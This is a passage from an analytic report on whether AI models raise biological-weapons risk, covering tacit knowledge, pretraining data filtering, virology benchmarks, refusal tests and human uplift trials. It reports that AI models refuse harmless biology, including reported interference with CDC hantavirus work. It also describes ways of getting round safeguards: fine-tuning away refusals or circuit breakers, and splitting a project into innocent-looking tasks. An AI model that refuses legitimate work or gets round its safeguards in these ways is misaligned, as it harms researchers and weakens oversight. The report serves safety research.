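The lesson depends on what counts as failure. Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, complained that Ouagrham-Gormley never clearly defines success in her book. She replied that she meant a tested weapon capable of causing mass casualties. By that standard the American and Soviet programmes succeeded, although their armed forces were dissatisfied with the results, and the other three failed. But Hymans points out that South Africa's programme did achieve its main assigned task of providing weapons for assassination. He also notes that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people in other circumstances, years before the programme had what she counts as a finished weapon. So her evidence is strongest on mass-casualty weapons and much weaker on smaller or cruder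 attacks.

It is also hard to tell why the programmes failed. Her framework has eight factors, among them management style, foreign help and political priority, and five cases are too few to separate their effects. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, asked for a table comparing the programmes on each factor. She agreed this was a good suggestion but feared it would oversimplify how the factors interact. Montgomery also thought the Soviet programme was too badly run to be a good test of what new technology could do under better management.

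Lack of interest could also explain part of the record. Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against military usefulness and bureaucratic factors in explaining whether states adopt such weapons. Philip Egert said in the roundtable that a terrorist group that can do great harm quickly by conventional means has little reason to spend years on something that may not work. The rarity of biological attacks is therefore only partly evidence that they are difficult.

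Aum Shinrikyo is the only non-state group among the five, and its failure would be unsurprising even if half of all such groups succeeded. Historians can also study only the programmes that came to light. Even so, the Soviet transfers are enough to refute the claim that access to text is equivalent to capability, because trained people with detailed instructions could not always repeat the work. The transfers cannot rule out that text sometimes makes the difference, especially for someone who already has most of the relevant skills.

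### Whether a responsive assistant changes the lesson

All the cases above predate chatbots. A Soviet engineer who got a puzzling result could not ask the instructions about it, as a user can ask a chatbot. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities that someone could describe, and argue that a model may be able to give guidance on each one.

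Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a man with no scientific training who taught himself to carry out a demanding project in another field, relying heavily on online sources, and used the result in an attack. His case shows that formal training is not always necessary. But he succeeded without a language model, by persisting and repeatedly correcting his mistakes, so his case is better evidence for the importance of sustained effort than for the importance of any one piece of information. They also chose him because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up rarely leave such a detailed record.

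Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists who work side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, but denies that they can do this with all of it. In her Georgetown Journal of International Affairs article, she shares the worry that novices can't spot a model's mistakes, and adds that even correct advice is only more text, which experts would still have to test in the laboratory.

A good assistant might do some of what the visiting scientists did in the Soviet example, by answering questions and spotting a misunderstanding. But it would not have built the original, and it could see the work only if the user supplied pictures or video. The user would still need most of the years of local testing. If an assistant shortened that testing, it would probably do so over a long series of exchanges, each prompted by the result of the last attempt.

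Kits and outsourced services might also weaken the historical lesson, because they reduce the skill a user needs. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, notes that some people have similar worries about automated laboratories that customers use remotely. If such services took over most of the practical work, more of what remained would be planning and interpretation, the parts a language model can help with most.

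It is uncertain how far this has gone. A kit works best for the routine task its maker had in mind, and using an outside service involves other people, who may ask what the work is for. Ouagrham-Gormley points out in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that since the 1980s commentators have claimed that one new technology after another would end the need for expertise. That record is a good reason to ask for evidence about the latest tools, preferably from watching people use them, but it can't show what those tools do. She made a similar point when Montgomery suggested letting hostile groups waste their time on biological weapons, objecting that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

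## Experiments that remove biology from training data

Experiments can show what a language model learns from published biology, which the historical cases cannot. Researchers can train two models in the same way, except that they leave some of the biology out of one model's pretraining data, and then compare what the two models can answer. The difference shows how much of a model's knowledge depends on the missing text.

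### How published text ends up in an answer

The simplest route is memorisation. A model may be able to reproduce a passage almost exactly if it appears verbatim many times in the pretraining data, as the text of a common software licence does. The model is much less likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it appears only once, in a specialist journal.

Models probably learn most facts from many texts that state them differently. Thousands of pages mention that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so deleting one from the training data would change almost nothing. Similarly, removing one paper would rarely prevent a model from learning a widely described laboratory technique.

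Documents about other subjects can also contain useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from short French phrases quoted in them. A model could similarly learn something about a technique from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless article.

Finally, a model can combine facts that no single training text contains together. If one page warns that a certain glue fails in the damp and another mentions that limestone cellars are usually damp, a model may advise against using the glue in a limestone cellar. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite several studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of their training text. They leave open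 whether a model could gain unsafe abilities this way from text that a filter has approved.

### Whether it matters that the text is public

Text can be public and still be of little use to a particular reader. The relevant biology may be scattered across papers that contradict each other, and a novice may not know which of them are out of date. A single answer that reconciles them can therefore add something even if everything the model learned was already public, which is the most common objection to the claim about a single answer.

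The objection still counts against the claim because it limits what an answer can add. The answer only saves time for someone who would have found and understood the text anyway. A model is also likely to be most reliable on points that many texts repeat, which are usually the easiest to find with a search engine. It could add the most on a point that appears in one obscure source, but it is more likely to lack that information or get it wrong.

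O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a version of the objection in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*, the most detailed public experiment on removing biology from training data. They reasoned that a model that has to search the web for hazardous text probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the search tool directly. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind. He now thinks he paid too much attention to the chatbots of 2025, and says he gains enormously from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, although he already knows how to code.

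His example is good evidence that help can be valuable even when the underlying information is public. However, it describes AI systems that carry out work continuously in a field that needs no laboratory, so it supports the worry about sustained help much better than the worry about one answer.

### Training a model that never read the text

*Deep Ignorance* was a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It started from the premise that refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in a model's parameters, where someone who alters the model can often recover it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained without the relevant text would be harder to misuse.

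*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests proxy knowledge so that its questions can be published safely. It introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and the developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 questions, according to the project summary of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. A high score on WMDP-Bio shows that a model knows facts related to the hazardous ones, but it is weak evidence that the model could guide anyone through a project. Tests with expert-level questions are meant to measure that ability more closely.

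The filter had two stages. In the first, software searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of papers that contain the proxy knowledge. It passed any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was roughly nine in ten. In the second, a small language model trained partly on examples labelled by experts selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The first stage takes little computing but is imprecise. In tests it caught 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Running both stages throughout added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

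The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models had the same design and the same amount of training text, so any consistent difference between them should come from the filtering. The "strong filter" removed everything that the first stage flagged. The "weak filter" did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but used both stages for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text.

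Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second version of the test, with 1,076 questions, that never showed the model the options together. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option.

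| Model | Proxy biology, options shown together | Proxy biology, options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The last column gives scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The unfiltered model averaged about 56% across MMLU and three tests of language and common sense, compared with 55.5% for the model trained with the strong filter and 57.9% for the one trained with the weak filter. Removing almost a tenth of the documents therefore did little measurable harm to general ability, which surprised the researchers. O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests do not capture. A virologist, for example, might still notice gaps in the model's knowledge.

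The filtered models' proxy scores are close to random chance, as EleutherAI describes them, only in the version that scores the options separately. When the options were shown together, the filtered models scored 9 or 10 percentage points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. The filtered models may have picked up clues from the options or worked out some answers from the ordinary biology that the filter left in, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

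The models were also weak by commercial standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, so there was not much proxy knowledge for filtering to remove. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing information by reasoning.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with a model's parameters can train it further on new text. To see whether this would undo the filtering, O'Brien and colleagues continued training the filtered models on the kind of papers the test questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model.

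For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a technique that alters a finished model so that hazardous topics disrupt its internal processing. This protection failed after a little further training, even on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The filtered models gained no proxy knowledge from those articles. This suggests that circuit breaking hid knowledge that remained in the model, while filtering prevented the model from learning much of it.

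O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and that someone who could manage a short run could probably manage a longer one. They think good training text may be the greater obstacle, because assembling it takes money and expert judgement, but they did not measure how great an obstacle it is. If they are right, filtering protects best against people who could not judge the missing literature for themselves, since someone who could assemble it probably needs the model less.

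The second way to restore the knowledge is to supply it with the question. With another model's help, the researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and put them to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

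The test gave each model a passage that contained the answer, so it left out the work of finding the right passage, which may be the hardest part for a novice. It does show that filtering removes what a model can recall but leaves its ability to explain what it reads. If a novice needs that explanation to use public text, filtering reduces the risk by less than the scores imply, especially when the model can search the web itself.

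O'Brien now worries that the paper gave too favourable a picture and that companies may treat filtering as a complete solution. He still thinks filtering is useful, but wants much more research on models that cannot reason about hazardous material even when someone provides it.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to suppress the proxy knowledge further. The additional training often raised the filtered models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology helped the models guess better. A rise of a few points on a multiple-choice test may therefore reflect no new knowledge.

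### Other filters and larger models

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the 2.9-point drop is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. The result agrees in direction with *Deep Ignorance*, but the drop is small and the model scored low even before filtering.

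Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on sample documents did not reliably predict how well it would work as a filter. The classifier that did best on their artificial examples gave worse results when they added it as a second check on real training text, and scores on the weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect the artificial examples differed too much from the real documents.

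OpenAI reported that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Casper and colleagues write that a later study found this filtering ineffective. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, and that removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a niche topic. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies do not usually disclose what they removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies could do this kind of work but were "incredibly secretive".

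It is also unclear how well filtering will work as models grow. Larger models tend to learn more from each document, so the documents that a filter misses could matter more. As a hypothetical example, if a million documents contained some piece of knowledge, a filter that caught 98% of them would miss 20,000, and a large model might need only a few of those to learn it.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. They deleted individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The filtered models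 scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on biology questions.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by filtering out the unwanted text and also training models to predict it badly. Their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much additional medical text to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. Both papers' results are encouraging for small models. *Deep Ignorance* used larger models, but none of the three papers used models close to the size of the leading commercial systems.

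The one much larger example concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training data. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, and it still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. Hacking also overlaps so heavily with ordinary programming that it may be a poor guide to biology. But if filtering had a similarly modest effect on a very capable model's biology, most of the ability would remain.

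A reader who replied to O'Brien's announcement of *Deep Ignorance* argued that a model that knows enough general science might reconstruct the missing knowledge from first principles, and that the only way to prevent this would be to weaken its general knowledge or reasoning. The 6.9-billion-parameter models showed little sign of being able to reconstruct it. It is an open question whether far more capable models could do so reliably.

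### Why filtering matters most for open-weight models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, then restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues use this contrast to show how little a developer can do after publishing a model's parameters. Users can switch off any filters that come with the model and train away its refusals, and people have already produced thousands of modified models with safeguards disabled.

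Refusals in an open-weight model offer little protection against a determined user, so the knowledge in its parameters matters much more. If the model can give a useful unsafe answer, anyone with a copy can obtain that answer repeatedly, and the developer cannot correct their copy. Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with each copy. Casper and colleagues also emphasise the benefits of open weights, including independent safety research and less concentration of power, which preventing all such releases would sacrifice.

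The company that runs a hosted model has more options. It can screen requests and replies, check who its customers are, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. It can also restore knowledge selectively, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest doing by giving trusted users a filtered model and a database of the specialist material. The model's ability to use supplied text would then be an advantage, although it is a weakness in an open-weight model.

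Developers could also store the knowledge in parts of the model that they can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on models trained on Wikipedia and found that it removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later method, GRAM, which adds neurons for a subject such as virology. Only those neurons learn from virology texts. The developer can delete them from the public version of the model and keep them in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

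In tests on models of up to five billion parameters, deleting the neurons worked about as well as filtering the training data. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did practical tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and it warns that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two.

### Proposals to restrict the data

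Filtering depends on each developer's willingness to do it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, proposes acting earlier by restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data with particular potential for misuse by AI. The proposal would sort data into five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels, with stricter controls at each level. Almost all biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly review the restrictions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a framework that would treat certain biological data the way hospitals treat health records.

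Restrictions of this kind would probably have little effect on a chatbot's answers in the near future, because chatbots learn biology mainly from written explanations, and copies of the published literature would remain available. The restricted datasets matter more for specialised models that learn directly from biological data, such as genetic sequences. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) distinguish the two kinds of model in discussing the proposal. The distinction may weaken because, as Jaime Yassif of the security organisation NTI points out, biological models are increasingly converging with language models.

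Supporters of open science worry that data controls would delay research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Scientists posted the genome of the new virus online in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. An exception for emergencies might preserve that speed, but somebody would have to decide quickly that an emergency had begun. Yassif considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range. A narrow rule could miss data that later proves hazardous, while a wide one would slow more legitimate research. American policy is also moving in the opposite direction with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets, according to Axios.

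*Position* (2026) raises a political objection to filtering. The tools that remove hazardous biology could also remove historical events or unwelcome opinions, and someone who filters a widely shared public dataset could influence other companies' models without their knowledge. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing exactly what they remove, but in biology that list would direct readers to the text the developer considered hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but kept the set of removed documents private as a precaution.

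## Tests that score a model's answers one at a time

A question test scores a model's answer to each question separately, so it bears more directly on the claim about a single answer than any other kind of evidence. Some tests measure whether a model has knowledge that could matter for misuse, and others measure whether it declines to provide that knowledge. An unsafe answer requires both knowledge and compliance, so one kind of score means little without the other.

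In the more careful tests, specialists write the questions, other specialists review them, and people with relevant training sit the test to provide a human baseline. WMDP-Bio's questions are public, but access to tests closer to practical or hazardous work is usually restricted. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), for example, offers its questions to organisations with a legitimate reason to evaluate models. It also keeps some questions back, which could help detect whether a model has trained on the rest.

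### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many of which include images. The virologists often started from small problems in their own experiments and aimed for questions that a search engine would not easily answer. The test focuses on methods with dual-use potential. SecureBio says it excludes general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

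Each question in the recommended format lists four to ten statements, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. If a question has six statements, someone who judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently, will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time. At 87% per statement, they would get it right about 43% of the time. A fairly modest improvement in judgement can therefore nearly double a score.

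Virology is also too broad for one person to master, so giving every expert every question would have made the experts look weaker than they are. Each expert instead received questions from their own sub-field that they had neither written nor reviewed. They could use the internet, and they still averaged 22.1%, as *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When the researchers compared it with each expert on that expert's own questions, it beat 94% of them. (AI Frontiers puts it at the 95th percentile.)

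This was a remarkable result for a model that the public could already use. o3 outscored 94% of the experts, but under the strict marking rule it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Each expert answered only part of the test, so an expert's score depends more on luck than o3's does.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. According to SecureBio, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. The next OpenAI model scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI had switched off its automatic biology filters for both assessments, so the scores measure what the models could answer, which may be more than an ordinary customer would receive.

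A revised version of the test, dated July 2026, has 279 questions, of which 107 use only text. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores for 13 open models, of which GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%. Beam itself scored 52%. The best open-weight models now score more than twice as high as the experts on these questions. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's score, which includes questions with images.

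An AI Frontiers article used the first results to argue that only a few hundred virologists from top programmes had such skills, while hundreds of millions of people can consult a chatbot, so the chance of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude. This assumes that people who use a model gain the skill on which researchers tested it, but they may gain much less. The article accepts that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

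### Why a low score says more than a high one

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, reviewed the biological tests that eight AI companies had reported. They concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to guide anyone through it, but one that can answer them may or may not be much help in practice.

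Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model could substantially help a novice, and that 95% of models that could help would pass a certain test, as would 60% of those that couldn't. If the model fails, the chance that it could help falls to about 5%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 40%. A pass would be more informative on a harder test that fewer unhelpful models could pass.

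Ho and Berg think better of the virology test than of similar tests. In one part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks, the model must find artificial errors inserted into published protocols. Someone in a lab could look up the correct protocol, so a high score may reflect a skill that nobody needs. They say many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. The virology test is harder and covers tacit knowledge with practical relevance. They think beating its expert baseline lends "special credibility" to the claim that models could give amateurs important help, although they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions.

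A low score is reassuring only if the model attempted the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts a refusal on the virology test as a wrong answer, so a model that refused most of the questions would score low even if it could answer them correctly. Anyone who later got past its refusals, as users of an open-weight model can, could then get the correct answers.

Several gaps separate a model's correct answer from a person's use of it. The most basic is that the test compares a model with an expert and does not measure uplift. Still, if specialists with internet access got most of the questions wrong, a quick search probably would not have turned up the answers, which supports the idea that a model can supply a fact its user could not have found.

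It also weakens the idea that such a fact is decisive, because those same specialists do successful laboratory work while missing nearly four-fifths of the questions in their own fields. They presumably rely on time, colleagues and repeated experiments, and some of their wrong answers were probably wrong about only one statement. So correct answers to these questions may save much effort without being essential. A novice has fewer other ways to solve a problem and might value the answer more, but would also need more help with everything else.

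The person must also ask the right question. In a test question, someone who understands the problem has already selected the relevant details. A beginner may not know that anything has gone wrong, or may describe the wrong symptom. The reply may also be wrong, and novices would have trouble noticing. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers are still wrong nearly half the time under the virology test's strict scoring rule. A partly correct answer might help, or it might mislead the person for weeks.

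Models can also perform strongly without being given statements to judge, as they are in this test. This matters because a person at work would ask an open question. Another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions that a model must answer in its own words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that open models scored up to 47.9% on it, while biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14%. A panel of three language models marked the answers against experts' criteria, so the exact figures depend on how accurately the panel marked.

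No written test measures manual skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg consider these the sceptics' main objections and think that existing tests barely address them, though they suspect that sceptics exaggerate the importance of manual skill. They argue that virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles, that much tacit knowledge is not manual, and that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. These replies are reasonable, but they do not show that a person who lacks the skill or the laboratory would get far with a correct answer.

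Ho and Berg think that, overall, the tests do not provide strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but do not rule it out either. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. Scores have risen since then, but higher scores on the same kind of test do little to resolve this ambiguity. Once every leading model passes a test, it also no longer shows differences between them.

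### What models decline to answer

Knowledge in a model is dangerous only if a user can extract it. BioTIER, which SecureBio released in July 2026, measures whether models refuse direct requests for such knowledge. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 requests, and each request went through three rounds of review and needed unanimous approval.

Marshall and colleagues sort the requests by what they think a model should do with them:

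- *Catastrophe Avoidance* contains 249 requests on a very narrow range of high-risk topics. The authors want developers to remove this material from pretraining data and models to refuse these requests from all ordinary users.
- *Biomedical DURC*, named after dual-use research of concern, contains 149 requests. Models should refuse them from the general public but could answer verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
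- *Related Biology* contains 144 requests that models should always answer. Some are plainly harmless. Others concern risky subjects but ask only for general or widely known information, so they test whether a model can recognise the safe side of the boundary.

The requests vary in tone, length and directness, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing every request that contained an alarming word. A panel of three language models judged whether each reply contained the information the user had asked for. A reply that gave the information counted as an answer even if it included a stern warning, and a reply that offered only generalities counted as a refusal.

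Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, giving each model every request ten times. On the first two sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and gpt-oss-120b had the highest among open-weight models, at 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model.

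Two models can have the same combined refusal rate but refuse different requests. A model that refused every request in the catastrophic set and answered every request in the other would score about 63%, and so would one that refused 63% of each set. The first would suit a verified virologist well, while the second would answer more than a third of the most dangerous requests.

The rates can also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models a few weeks after the first run, with the same requests and the same marking:

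| Model | Risky requests refused, May 2026 | Risky requests refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model in May, but nearly all of them did by July. A refusal rate therefore depends on how the service is set up on the day of the test as much as on the model, and a company can change the rate without announcing a new version.

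The most permissive model gave a substantive answer to 95% of the risky requests, and only ten of the 398 were reliably refused by every model. If a person can get much the same answer from another company's model, a single unsafe answer from a well-guarded model adds little to what is available, but that model's refusals also protect less. For this reason, Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum standard. They warn that uniform rules could also create shared blind spots, and they found one topic, which they do not name, on which most of the models answered every request.

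BioTIER does not check whether answers are correct or useful, so it is unclear how interchangeable they are. Marshall and colleagues call the results an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of uplift. A permissive but weaker model might answer nearly everything and get much of it wrong. The test also makes only one request, in English, and does not try to persuade a model that refuses. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that someone can divide a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. A model could refuse every request in BioTIER's risky sets and still help with all of those tasks.

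### The cost of refusing legitimate biology

On BioTIER, the models that refused the most risky requests also refused the most harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues found that the two strictest models' unnecessary refusals clustered around the subjects closest to the boundary between harmless and risky. A student asking about ordinary cell biology would therefore meet few such refusals, but people who study dangerous pathogens to stop them work much nearer to that boundary.

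During an outbreak of hantavirus, a rodent-borne infection that can kill, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered when researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to work with information about the pathogen. Digital Trends reported this in a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The outbreak was probably the one aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius. Axios' *Hantavirus response stokes questions about CDC* (2026) reported that the agency began to evacuate 17 Americans from the Canary Islands that May. The account of Claude's restrictions is second-hand and doesn't establish how much time the researchers lost or whether the delay affected any patient. It does show that unnecessary refusals can affect the people whose work most obviously protects the public.

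OpenAI has favored fewer refusals. Its executives reportedly told staff that models should not refuse too often because this could block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. In SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release, the model answered 99% of BioTIER's safe requests but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones.

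If a company received 100 dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones, all similar to those in BioTIER, a model with Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores would refuse about 96 of the dangerous requests and 2,370 of the harmless ones. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would refuse about 66 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. The stricter model therefore refuses roughly 75 extra harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it stops. That tradeoff is worthwhile if one dangerous answer has a real chance of contributing to a catastrophe, but not if the answer merely repeats what another chatbot would provide. In practice, the ratio of harmless to dangerous requests is probably much higher than 100 to one, although most harmless requests are also more clearly harmless than BioTIER's.

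Companies can make a model safer without making it less useful, at least up to a point. Marshall and colleagues cite Gemini 3.1 Pro as evidence. Its refusals of risky requests rose by 28 percentage points between May and July, while its answers to harmless requests changed by no more than about two points. But a model that starts with few refusals is easier to improve, and Gemini was still more than 20 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the risky requests.

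Giving verified scientists more access would reduce the conflict further. AI Frontiers proposed default filters that companies would lift for researchers who show a legitimate purpose, and Marshall and colleagues recommend something similar for their middle set. They acknowledge that scientists may share their login details, that impostors may fool the checks, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. CDC staff should pass such a check easily, but it would help in an outbreak only if they had completed it beforehand.

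## Controlled trials of people working with and without a model

Testing a model with questions measures what it can write, which may differ from what a reader can do with the reply. Researchers have therefore begun to compare people who are given a model with people who are not. They have done this with written plans, difficult biology questions and, in a few cases, harmless laboratory work. Recent models greatly improved people's results on the written tasks, but the gains in the laboratory were small or uncertain. None of the trials measured the effect of a single answer, because everyone who had a model could keep asking it questions.

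### How a trial separates the model's help from everything else

Suppose a cookery school wants to know whether a baking app works. If it compares students who chose the app with students who didn't, the app may look good only because keener students chose it. If the school instead assigns the app by coin toss, keen and experienced students should be split about equally between the two groups, and a large difference in the loaves is probably due to the app. The teacher judging the loaves should not know who used it.

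Trials of language models compare people who have a model with a control group that can usually use the internet but not its AI tools. The difference between the groups therefore measures uplift over the internet alone. It depends on both the model's knowledge and how well people use the model.

Researchers can hide the groups from the people who grade the work, but not from the participants, who know whether they have a model and may try harder or feel more confident if they do. Careful teams also register their main measure before they see any results, because otherwise they could look through dozens of comparisons and report the one that came out well.

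### Written plans and difficult questions

The first studies were small and used models that are now obsolete. In 2023 Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training got alarming information from chatbots within an hour, but no group tried the same exercise with a search engine. A RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, published the following year, included an internet-only group and found no statistically significant difference between its attack plans and those of participants who had a model. Some participants had trouble with refusals because they were using the public versions of the models.

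In a 2024 study, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from chance.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025. Its participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that the graders counted as critical failures. Anthropic presents this as an update to the null result from 2023, arguing that models had improved a great deal since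 then. Better models are a plausible explanation, but removing the refusals may also have contributed.

Plans with fewer critical failures may still contain some. After a trial with an earlier model, Anthropic said that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The company also calls written trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the persistence a real project would require.

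Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran a much longer written trial with SecureBio. The trial, described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, covered eight sets of tasks, and the most involved took up to 13 hours. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered sets of written questions over two months, alternating between having several leading models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did long computer-based tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

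Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a bit more than a threefold increase. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), not of accuracies. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, leaves little doubt that the models helped.

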